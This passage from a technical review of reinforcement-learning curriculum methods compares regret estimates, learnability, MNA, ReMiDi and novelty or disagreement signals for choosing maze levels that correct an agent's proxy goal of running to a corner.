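Each extra policy needs its own experience. Training twenty policies on random levels in the cheese mazes would take 4 billion steps and over 13 hours on one GPU. Training the 59 needed for a 95% chance that both goals appear in the ensemble at p = 0.05 would take about 39 hours. This is feasible for a small maze, but one run in the original Procgen maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified takes about 40 GPU hours, so twenty policies would take 800. Enhanced POET, with 40 active agents, ran for about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

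Sharing most of a network among the members would reduce the computation needed, but it would also make their goals more alike. If the shared part hasn't learned to represent the cheese, none of the policies built on it can seek the cheese.

Scoring takes less computation than training if the ensemble members only evaluate states from the main agent's trajectory. But if each member has to play every new level, five members could need up to 1.9 billion steps just for scoring in a cheese-maze run with about three million new levels.

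However, those extra episodes would provide a better regret estimate. On the level where the main agent runs to the corner and gets nothing, an ensemble member that reaches the cheese in eleven steps gets a return of 0.990. Using the highest return of any member instead of the agent's own highest return would raise the regret estimate from 0 to 0.990, the true value. Unlike action disagreement, this estimate doesn't rise when policies take different but equally short routes. But it still depends on at least one member having learned to go to the cheese.

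## Better regret estimates and learnability scores as alternatives

The main objection to adding a diversity, novelty or disagreement signal is that it would be better to repair the faulty regret estimate, which the added signal leaves in place. ACCEL supports this objection, because with an exact solver it succeeded at every positive base rate in the cheese mazes. Two proposed replacements for the usual estimates, learnability and Maximised Negative Advantage, often improve performance on new levels. However, both give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, so neither would select a disambiguating level that a mouse always fails because it runs to the corner. Even exact regret can be a poor guide if the agent can't observe everything it needs to know.

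### Learnability

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford and colleagues score a level by how inconsistently the agent solves it. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts,

learnability = p(1 − p)

The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and it is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds. The reasoning is that the agent has a chance p of a success it can learn from and 1 − p of room to improve, so p(1 − p) roughly measures expected improvement. This product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome.

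Their method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), measures p directly. By default, it draws 5,000 random levels every 50 policy updates, runs the policy on each for 2,000 steps and stores the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability. Until the next refresh, the agent trains on a mix of stored levels and new random ones.

Rutherford and colleagues first checked whether the usual regret estimates find learnable levels. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot steers around obstacles using laser distance readings, and collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. On solvable levels, a higher success rate means lower regret, so a score that rises with the success rate favours the wrong levels. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that mastered levels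 often scored as high as learnable ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic causes these problems, because returns are hard to predict from a partial view of the level.

The levels in the buffers showed the same problem:

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay buffers | 0.01–0.02 | 0.84–0.85 |
| ACCEL buffers | 0.01 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Random levels sampled by SFL | 0.01 | 0.69 |
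| Levels selected by SFL | 0.22 | 0.59 |

To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the levels where it did worst. SFL did better than the other methods on these worst levels in both JaxNav and Minigrid, although average success rates were similar. Prioritized replay and ACCEL also did better when they scored levels by learnability instead of MaxMC. The extra sampling took little time because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL, compared with 84 for PLR⊥.

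One comparison supports improving the regret estimate. Rutherford and colleagues also ran SFL with the score 1 − p and restricted it to solvable levels, which makes the score close to true regret. This version matched SFL in JaxNav, but it performed poorly when it could also sample unsolvable levels, because it prioritized them. The better score therefore needed information about which levels were solvable, and that information did not come from the agent's own attempts.

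### Levels the agent never solves

Learnability gives the same score to a mastered level and to one the agent fails because it pursues a proxy goal. For the mouse that has learned to run to the corner, the scores might look like this (the success rates are invented):

| Level | p | Learnability | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never reached | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
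| Cheese elsewhere, reached by luck | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Cheese in the corner, winding maze | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SFL's 2,000 steps allow about fifteen full attempts at a cheese maze, so a mouse with a 2% success rate has a 26% chance of reaching the cheese at least once. Even if it did, the winding maze would still rank higher. SFL would also sample fewer levels than PLR⊥. A cheese-maze run has about 6,000 policy updates, so SFL would refresh its buffer about 120 times and sample about 600,000 levels. At the lowest base rate, about six of these would be disambiguating, compared with about thirty for PLR⊥.

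Keys and Chests would need a different formula, because an agent there can open some of the chests. Rutherford and colleagues suggest the variance of returns for such cases. But the returns of a mouse that always hoards keys hardly vary on disambiguating levels, so this score would be low too.

An agent can learn from a level it has never solved, so a score of zero can be too low. If the critic predicts a reward in the corner and the mouse finds none there, the policy update makes the mouse less likely to run to the corner. It then has a better chance of finding the cheese on later attempts.

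Favouring levels the agent never solves would not work either, because most of them would be impossible, as with selection by lowest return. If α is 0.001 and the mouse solves every corner level that isn't walled off but no disambiguating ones, only about one in two hundred of the levels it never solves is both solvable and disambiguating. The mouse's returns are zero on all the levels it never solves, so no score computed from returns alone can pick out the useful ones.

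*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a similar problem in the survival game Craftax, where a language model writes levels with their own objectives. The game also gives rewards for things like collecting resources, and the agent may pursue those instead of the objective. Its success rate is then low, just as it would be if the level were too hard. The paper's remedy is a bonus for completing the objective, worth at least twice the agent's recent return on the full game. This wouldn't help in the cheese mazes, because reaching the cheese is already the only source of reward.

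### Maximised Negative Advantage

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead and colleagues propose an estimate that needs far fewer attempts than learnability does. Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA) compares the best prospects the agent had during an attempt with what the attempt led to. For each step t, let

Rₙ(t) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

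This is the reward from the next n steps plus the critic's prediction of what follows. The shortfall after n steps is

Gₙ(t) = max over k ≤ n of Rₖ(t) − Rₙ(t)

and the score averages these shortfalls over the episode:

MNA = solved · (1/T) · Σₜ (1 − λ) · Σₙ λⁿ · Gₙ(t)

The factor "solved" is 1 if the agent has ever solved the level and 0 otherwise. The weights λⁿ reduce the influence of shortfalls over longer stretches.

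If the critic were exactly right and the environment had no randomness, the maximum would be a return that the agent could achieve by repeating its first k steps and then following its current policy. The best possible return must be at least that high, so the shortfall from the starting state would be a lower bound on regret. A learned critic can overestimate, in which case the bound no longer holds.

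For example, suppose the critic predicts 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.3, and the attempt ends without reward. Ignoring discounting, the shortfall from the first step to the end is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. Positive value loss would be zero because the outcome was worse than the critic predicted at every step. Mead and colleagues argue that difficult levels tend to produce shortfalls like this one.

They tested MNA in Minigrid, in a version of Minigrid with a key and a locked door, and in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The table shows the share of hand-designed test levels solved, averaged over eight runs.

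| Environment and method | Positive value loss | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, prioritized replay | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Minigrid, ACCEL | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Minigrid with key, prioritized replay | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Minigrid with key, ACCEL | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Sokoban, prioritized replay | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sokoban, ACCEL | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

SFL's solve rates in the three environments were 0.88, 0.68 and 0.02. MNA helped most in the mazes with a key. In most random mazes of this kind, the agent can ignore the key and walk to the goal, so levels that require the key are rare, much like disambiguating levels. But the goal is the same in both kinds of maze, so these results concern a missing skill rather than a proxy goal.

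MNA is not always the better estimate, since ACCEL did much better with MaxMC in Sokoban. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may suit environments where a large share of the solvable random levels are already difficult.

### Can MNA score a level that has never given a reward?

The shortfall part of MNA can detect a proxy goal that positive value loss misses. Suppose the critic predicts 0.98 throughout an episode in which the mouse goes to the corner and waits until time runs out. The final shortfall is 0.98, but with λ = 0.95 it hardly affects much earlier steps. Averaged over 128 steps, the score is about 0.15, which is well below the true regret of 0.99, but positive value loss would be zero.

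However, the "solved" factor reduces the score to zero if the mouse has never reached the cheese on that level. Mead and colleagues added this factor because an overconfident critic could also produce high scores for impossible levels. Without it, if the critic predicts a reward in the corner, a maze with the cheese walled off would score about as highly as one where the mouse could reach it.

One lucky success on the level is enough to restore the score. MNA could therefore help disambiguate levels that the mouse solves occasionally, but not those it never solves. The same is true of the cheese-maze estimate based on the highest return seen.

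Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second agent to estimate the best possible return, which would avoid relying on the first agent's luck. But the second agent may learn the same proxy. Mead and colleagues describe a similar failure with PAIRED in the mazes with a key, where the second agent had trained on the same levels as the first and so was also unlikely to use the key.

How well MNA works also depends on the generator. When the mazes with a key grew to 21 × 21 squares, agents trained by prioritized replay with MNA solved 43% of the test levels. Agents trained with a learned generator that used the same score and built each maze as the agent explored it solved 80%, but training took about four times as long.

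### Regret that no policy can remove

Even an exact solver can select the wrong levels when the agent has only a partial view. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation and illustrate it with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other, and the agent can't tell which maze it is in. It gets a reward of 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one.

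If the agent turns left with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) in the first maze and 2q in the second. Turning left half the time makes both equal to 1, and any other probability makes one of them larger. If there are also ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal, regret in those is at most 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret keeps choosing the T-mazes, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them.

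This also weakens the protection against proxy goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner could have a regret of 0.9 on every ordinary disambiguating maze and still meet the minimax regret objective, because its worst-case regret of 1 is the lowest achievable.

Beukman and colleagues tested the problem using exact regret. In one game, the agent must pull the correct lever out of 64, and some levels show it the answer. Rewards and penalties are ten times as large on levels that hide the answer, so PLR⊥ trained the agent almost entirely on those. The agent learned to guess, and its choices remained effectively random even when it could see the answer.

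Their remedy is to settle the highest-regret levels first and then move on:

1. Find a policy that minimises worst-case regret, along with the levels a regret-maximising teacher would choose against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Minimise worst-case regret on the remaining levels, changing only the policy's behaviour in other situations.
4. Repeat until the teacher has covered every level.

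In theory, each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and can't increase the worst-case regret on the rest. The practical version, ReMiDi, trains with several buffers in turn and rejects levels on which the agent's trajectory could also have come from a level in an earlier buffer. In the lever game, the ReMiDi agent chose correctly whenever it could see the answer and did as well as the PLR⊥ agent when it couldn't. It also did better than the PLR⊥ agent on ordinary mazes after training with T-mazes.

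ReMiDi requires knowing which trajectories are possible on a given set of levels. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their test environments, but more complex environments would probably need a learned model. They designed the tests to cause stagnation and acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that a method using imperfect regret estimates is less likely to keep selecting the same levels with irreducible regret. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

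Learnability doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that has to guess in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the level keeps the maximum learnability score of 0.25 however long the agent trains. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* suggests that such floors, below which training can't lower a level's score, may emerge under any scoring function. A novelty score could fall as the T-mazes become familiar, unless random observations keep it high (the noisy-TV problem). ReMiDi itself uses information beyond regret, because it compares the trajectories that different levels can produce.

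### Repairing the estimate or adding a signal

The two approaches address different reasons for missing a disambiguating level:

| Why selection misses the level | Learnability or MNA | Exact regret | Second signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves it occasionally, but its regret estimate is low | Can help | Fixes it | Helps if the level ranks highly on the signal |
| The agent has never solved it | Scores zero | Fixes it | Helps if the level ranks highly on the signal |
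| Other levels have higher regret that can't fall | Little help | Does not fix it | May help if the signal falls with practice |
| The generator never produces it | No help | No help | No help |

Exact regret is clearly preferable when the agent sees the whole level and a solver is available. The solver needs the environment's rules and the intended reward function, and the level must be small enough to solve. Learnability needs many attempts per level and a clear definition of success, while MNA needs a reasonably accurate critic and at least one success. A second signal needs none of these, but it only helps if the disambiguating level differs from other levels in something the signal measures.

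Including regret among the selection criteria also helps filter out impossible levels. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, only 2.7% of randomly sampled task-level combinations were solvable, but selection by MaxMC eventually filled the buffer almost entirely with solvable ones.

Mixing in a second signal weakens the bound on regret fairly little in theory, even if the regret estimate is exact. Suppose the agent can observe the whole level, and the share of training allocated by regret, 1 − w, goes to the level with the highest regret. If the agent's average regret in training is at most ε, its regret on that level is at most ε/(1 − w). With w = 0.5, that is 2ε instead of ε. If the regret estimate misses the level but the second signal ranks it first, the bound is ε/w, which is also 2ε. If both rank it near the bottom, neither bound applies, and training can leave the mouse's habit of running to the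 corner uncorrected.

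## The signals compared on the same maze levels

The signals can score the same disambiguating level differently. In a constructed example, a mouse that always runs to the corner is placed in a maze with the cheese somewhere else. True regret is about 0.99, but the sampled regret estimate is zero. Occupancy distance and density novelty can both rank the level highly, but only with some choices of features. They do so partly because the episode continues after the mouse reaches the empty corner. World-model error and critic disagreement would probably be high only for a short time. Policy disagreement is informative mainly when at least one policy in the ensemble goes to the cheese.

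This comparison is an illustration, not an experiment. It uses the rules and settings from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, but the mouse's behaviour and the simplified versions of the signals are invented.

### The constructed levels

Two levels have the same walls and starting square, which is ten steps from the top-left corner. In the corner level, the cheese is in that corner. In the moved-cheese level, it is twelve steps from the start and off the mouse's route. The mouse can only move up, left, down or right, so it waits in the corner by pushing against the edge of the grid.

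| | Corner level | Moved-cheese level |
|---|---|---|
| What the mouse does | Reaches the cheese on step 10 | Reaches the corner on step 10 and waits there until step 128 |
| Return | 0.991 | 0 |
| Best possible return | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| True regret | 0 | 0.989 |
| Sampled regret estimate | 0 | 0 |

The best possible return on the moved-cheese level is 0.999¹¹, or about 0.989. An exact solver would therefore rank this level near the top of the buffer.

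### When the sampled estimate is zero

The sampled estimate is zero if all episodes so far have earned the same return, for example when the mouse has never reached the cheese. The mastered corner level, the moved-cheese level and a maze with the cheese walled off all have an estimate of zero.

The settings make a zero especially likely on the first visit, which determines whether a new level enters the buffer. The algorithm runs the policy for 128 steps, the maximum length of an episode. A mouse that waits in the corner therefore finishes exactly one episode, and its highest and average returns are equal.

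Even a lucky success would hardly raise the first estimate. Suppose the mouse happens to reach the cheese after 12 steps, then restarts the level and reaches it after another 116. The two returns are 0.989 and 0.891, so the higher one is only 0.049 above their average. If the estimate counts only finished episodes, this is the highest value it can take on this level, because two episodes can fit into 128 steps only if the first one succeeds.

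The success would correct the estimate on the next visit, but that visit happens only if the level has stayed in the buffer. The mouse also starts training with no habits, so some disambiguating levels can enter the buffer, and the mouse can succeed on them, before it learns to run to the corner.

### Occupancy distance based on positions

DIPLR scores a level by the Wasserstein distance between the agent's behaviour on it and its behaviour on the most similar level in the buffer. Suppose the comparison uses only the mouse's position and measures the distance between two positions in steps.

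On the corner level, the mouse spends equal time at each distance from ten steps to one step from the corner, so its average distance is 5.5 steps. Reaching the corner ends the episode, so the mouse never acts from there. On the moved-cheese level, it spends 118 of 128 steps in the corner, and its average distance from the corner is 0.43 steps. The Wasserstein distance between the two levels is the difference between these averages, about 5.1 steps.

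Other levels in the buffer may be more similar:

| Level compared with the moved-cheese level | Distance in steps |
|---|---|
| Same walls and start, cheese in the corner | 5.1 |
| Cheese in the corner, mouse starts on the last square before it | 1.3 |
| Another level with the cheese elsewhere, mouse also starts ten steps from the corner | At most 0.9 |

A random set of 4,096 corner levels would include about 49 with the mouse starting next to the corner, so the diversity score is more likely to be about 1.3 than 5.1. Even 1.3 could be high, because the set would have about 24 levels for each starting square, and many of these would closely match another level with nearly the same route.

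The score drops once a second disambiguating level enters the buffer. On both levels the mouse spends nearly all its time in the corner, so each becomes the other's nearest neighbour. DIPLR could therefore give one such level a high score, but it would then be less likely to keep several, even if the cheese is in a different place in each. The mouse probably needs practice with many cheese positions to stop running to the corner.

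The mouse's position also makes some useless levels look distinctive. If walls seal the mouse into a small space, it spends the whole episode on a few squares. If few other levels keep the mouse in that part of the grid, the level gets a high diversity score even though the mouse can learn nothing from it.

### The same comparison in Cheese on a Dish

In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either object ends the episode. Suppose two levels both have the dish ten steps from the start. In the first, the cheese is on the dish, and in the second, it is twelve steps away in another direction. A mouse that has learned to run to the dish takes the same ten steps on both levels.

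The two occupancy distributions are identical, so the distance between them is zero. The mouse's experience differs only in reward, which is 1 on one level and 0 on the other, and occupancy distance ignores reward. If the level with the cheese on the dish is already in the buffer, the disambiguating level gets the lowest possible diversity score.

The 5.1-step difference in Cheese in the Corner therefore comes from a rule about when episodes end. The difference would disappear if that environment also ended the episode when the agent reached the corner, whether or not the cheese was there. It is mostly luck that the difference exists, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not design the rule to help choose levels.

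### Occupancy distance based on whole observations

DIPLR could compare everything the agent observes instead of just the mouse's position. In Cheese in the Corner, the agent observes three 15 × 15 grids, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Each grid includes a fixed border one cell wide.

Measuring the distance between two mazes by counting the cells that differ gives walls far more weight than cheese. Each of the 169 cells inside the border has a 25% chance of being a wall, so two random mazes differ at a given cell with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, or in about 63 cells on average. Moving the cheese changes two cells, the one it leaves and the one it enters.

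The number of walls can affect the diversity score more than the position of the cheese. A wall differs from the same cell in a random maze 75% of the time, while an open cell differs 25% of the time. Each extra wall therefore adds half a cell to the average distance from other mazes, and four extra walls add as much as moving the cheese. About a quarter of random mazes have at least four more walls than average. The diversity score would mostly favour mazes with many walls, regardless of where the cheese is.

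Comparing whole observations therefore brings back the dependence on level parameters that Li and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A distance that gives more weight to the cheese would fix this example, but someone would have to know that the cheese matters. Other features would matter in other environments.

### Density novelty with one Gaussian per cell

A simple version of CENIE's novelty score fits a separate bell curve to each cell of the observation, using many recent levels with the cheese in the corner. It leaves out actions, and adds 0.01 to each variance, as Teoh and colleagues did in Minigrid.

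If a cell never changes in the recent levels, a change of 1 in that cell adds 50 nats to the novelty score. A nat is a unit of log-likelihood, and each extra nat means the observation is about 2.7 times less likely under the model.

| Change in the level | Effect on the novelty score |
|---|---|
| No cheese in the corner | +50 nats |
| Cheese on a square that never had it before | +50 nats |
| One extra wall | +1.3 nats |
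| Random variation in the walls | Standard deviation of about 7 nats |

Moving the cheese adds 100 nats, about as much as 79 extra walls. Wall positions vary between levels, so their variances are much larger and an unusual wall adds little. The cheese is also visible at every step, so averaging over the episode doesn't dilute its effect. In a buffer of 4,096 otherwise ordinary levels, the moved-cheese level would almost certainly rank first.

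Waiting in the corner raises the average a little more, by about 17 nats. The mouse did not act from that square in recent training, so its presence there contributes 50 nats per step, compared with about 31 for a square it occupies once in every 169 steps. The difference of 19 nats applies to 118 of the 128 steps.

Occupancy distance counts each changed cell equally, whereas the density model gives far more weight to cells that normally stay the same. A disambiguating level therefore stands out if the property that distinguishes the goals has been constant in training. A change in any other constant property, such as wall colour, would stand out just as much.

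### How the mixture and the window change the result

CENIE's actual mixture could perform much worse than one Gaussian per cell. CENIE fits at least six components to trajectories from only 32 levels. Walls differ far more between levels than within one, so each component would probably cover about five whole levels with similar layouts.

About 40 of the 169 squares would be open in all five levels. The model would then treat those squares as always open, and each wall on one of them in a new maze would add 50 nats. A typical new maze has about ten such walls. Even if the mixture uses whichever component fits best, the random variation between new mazes is roughly 100 nats, about the same as the effect of moving the cheese. A moved-cheese level with average walls would rank around 650th in a buffer of 4,096. At the sharp temperatures used in the maze experiments, novelty would give a level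 of that rank almost no replay probability.

A longer window reduces the problem. The cheese experiments ran 256 levels in parallel, so a window of 32 levels covers an eighth of one batch. With a window of 256 levels and fifteen components, each component would cover about seventeen levels, and few squares would be open in all of them. Variation from the walls would fall below 30 nats, and the moved cheese would again stand out.

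Novelty also fades as disambiguating levels enter the window, though not completely. With one Gaussian per cell and a window of 32 levels, as before, including the moved-cheese level in the window lowers that level's cheese score from 100 to about 23 nats. A level with the cheese on another square still scores about 62, because no recent level had cheese there. Even if half the levels in the window have randomly placed cheese, a new level with randomly placed cheese scores about 47 nats more than a corner level. Selecting for novelty therefore helps the mouse practise many cheese positions, which occupancy distance based on positions would not encourage.

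### Features that leave out the cheese

The 100 nats disappear if CENIE uses network features that don't depend on the cheese. In Minigrid, Teoh and colleagues took the features from the hidden state of the agent's recurrent network. The agents in the cheese mazes have a dense layer instead of a recurrent one, so the closest equivalent would be that layer's output.

A mouse that has learned to run to the corner doesn't need to know where the cheese is. If its network has learned to ignore the grid that marks the cheese, moving the cheese doesn't change the features. The score would then depend only on the walls and the mouse's position. The long wait in Cheese in the Corner might still make the level look novel, but Cheese on a Dish has no such wait.

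Compressing the observations with a separately trained variational autoencoder, as Teoh and colleagues suggest, might not help. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct each observation from its compressed version, and if the cheese has always been in the corner, it can put the cheese back there without storing anything about it. Using raw observations avoids this problem, but a mixture with full covariances would need 228,150 parameters per component for the 675 cells, while 32 rollouts of 128 steps provide only 4,096 observations.

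A restricted view causes a similar problem. In Minigrid, the agent sees only a 5 × 5 area, so it might never see a goal twelve steps away. The score could then reflect that the goal is missing from the corner, but not where it is now.

### Novelty in the other two mazes

In Cheese on a Dish, moving the cheese off the dish adds nothing to the signal if each cell has its own Gaussian. Both objects already appear all over the maze in ordinary levels, always on the same square as each other. Only their separation is new in the disambiguating level, and a model that treats cells independently can't represent it.

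A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can represent which cells change together. If it had the six grids that mark the dish and enough levels to learn the relationship, separating the cheese from the dish would add about 70 nats. But with only 32 levels in the window, most squares would not have held either object, so the model would give nearly the same score whether the cheese and dish were together on one new square or apart on two.

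Keys and Chests is a better case for novelty. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and disambiguating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With one Gaussian per cell and enough levels to estimate how often each cell contains an object, each key adds about 18 nats to the novelty score and each chest about 7. Swapping seven chests for seven keys therefore raises the score by about 76 nats before the mouse has moved.

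Hoarding keys then raises the score further. The observation includes a row of cells for the keys the mouse is carrying, and on ordinary levels the mouse can never carry more than three. Each key beyond the third turns on a cell that has always been off. This adds 50 nats for as long as the mouse holds the key, but removes the 18 nats the key contributed on the map.

The sampled regret estimate ranked these levels too low in the experiments with ACCEL. Novelty might therefore correct this error, provided the features include the number of keys. Nobody has tested this, and a short window or a mixture that groups levels by their walls could still hide the effect.

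### World-model error

A world model can probably predict the moved-cheese level easily. Walls differ from level to level, so the model has to learn to copy stationary objects from one observation to the next, and it may copy the cheese correctly the first time the cheese appears in a new place.

At first, the model might predict that the cheese is in the corner, where it has always been, which would make two of the 675 cells wrong at every step. It might also predict that the episode ends when the mouse reaches the corner. Both errors could disappear long before the mouse stops running to the corner.

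In TRACED, Cho and colleagues average the prediction error over the agent's own episode, so the timing of an error matters. The step when the mouse arrives in the corner makes up only 1/128 of the score, while the steps it spends waiting there make up 92%. In Cheese on a Dish, there is no wait, and the mouse never collects the cheese separately from the dish, so the transition error can reveal the disambiguating level only if the model makes a mistake in copying the cheese.

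WAKER's exploration policy might discover more because it seeks out places where the ensemble's predictions disagree. Collecting the cheese away from the corner, or without the dish, would be a new event, and the policy would have an incentive to reach it if the ten networks predicted different outcomes. But collecting the cheese ends the episode, so each episode can include at most one such event, and the networks' predictions about it may soon converge.

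Rigter and colleagues found a preference for complex levels, but it would not help here because the corner level and the moved-cheese level have the same walls. A more complicated maze with the cheese in the corner could easily have a larger prediction error than either.

### Critic disagreement

Three critics trained only on levels with the cheese in the corner would all predict a return of about 0.99 on the moved-cheese level, so the spread of their predictions would be close to zero.

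The critics might disagree when first given the moved-cheese level because they started with different random weights. If a cell of the observation has always been zero, the weights attached directly to it receive no updates and keep their starting values. Moving the cheese turns that cell on, which brings those untrained weights into use. This effect is less likely in a convolutional network, which uses the same weights at many positions, and it might be small in any case.

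As the critics learn from the mouse's failures, their spread could briefly be high. If one critic still predicts 0.99 and the other two predict 0, the standard deviation is 0.47, and the level could look like the frontier goals that Zhang and colleagues wanted to select. The spread falls back to zero once all three predict 0.

If the score averages critic disagreement over a whole trajectory instead of using only the starting state, it depends on how episodes end. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse would spend most of the trajectory waiting in an empty corner, a situation the critics haven't trained on. In Cheese on a Dish, the trajectory would end at the dish, so the score would have to come from the critics' disagreement over the cheese being elsewhere.

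### Policy disagreement

If one policy runs to the corner and another goes to the cheese, they would disagree at nearly every step of the moved-cheese level, including the whole time the first mouse waits in the corner.

If every policy takes the same route to the corner, the disagreement is zero for the first ten steps. It might then rise by accident, because there is no action for standing still and no policy has learned what to do in an empty corner. One policy can wait by pushing up and another by pushing left. If two policies strongly prefer different directions, their average disagreement over the episode is 0.48.

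The accidental disagreement would raise the disambiguating level's rank even though every policy has the same proxy goal. But it could also raise the rank of a maze where walls keep the mouse from reaching the cheese. The accidental disagreement disappears in Cheese on a Dish, where the episode ends at the dish. Comparing where the policies finish would remove it in both environments, since all the mice end up in the corner. The score would then be high only if some policy had learned to go elsewhere.

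If one of the policies reaches the cheese, its return can also correct the regret estimate. The long wait and the choice of features do not affect this correction.

### Summary of the signals

The evidence column shows whether experiments have tested the method's effect on which goal agents learn or only on their performance.

| Signal | What it responds to | When it misses a disambiguating level | Irrelevant levels it favours | Main computing cost | Evidence |
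|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled regret estimate | The gap between the highest return seen and the current return | All attempts have earned the same return | Non-disambiguating levels where results vary | Running the policy on new levels to score them | Goals |
| Exact regret | The gap between the best possible return and the current return | Other levels have higher regret that can't fall | Mazes with the cheese in the corner where the mouse gets lost | Solving every level | Goals |
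| Occupancy distance (DIPLR) | Behaviour or observations unlike those on other stored levels | The agent behaves the same way, a similar level is in the buffer, or walls dominate the distance | Crowded mazes and unusual routes | Rerunning the policy on stored levels and comparing pairs of trajectories | Performance |
| Density novelty (CENIE) | States and actions that are rare in recent training | The features leave out what distinguishes the goals, or variation in the walls hides it | Unusual layouts and random detail | Refitting the mixtures | Performance |
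| World-model error (WAKER and TRACED) | Transitions that the model predicts badly | The model predicts the level well while the agent still has the wrong goal | Complex levels, and random ones if the error measure includes chance | Training the world model | Performance |
| Critic disagreement | Differences between predicted returns | The critics all predict success at the proxy, or all predict failure | Winding mazes that the agent sometimes solves | Training extra critics | Performance when choosing goals; untested for ranking levels |
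| Policy disagreement | Differences between the policies' actions | Every policy has learned the proxy | Mazes with several equally short routes | Training extra policies | Untested for ranking levels |
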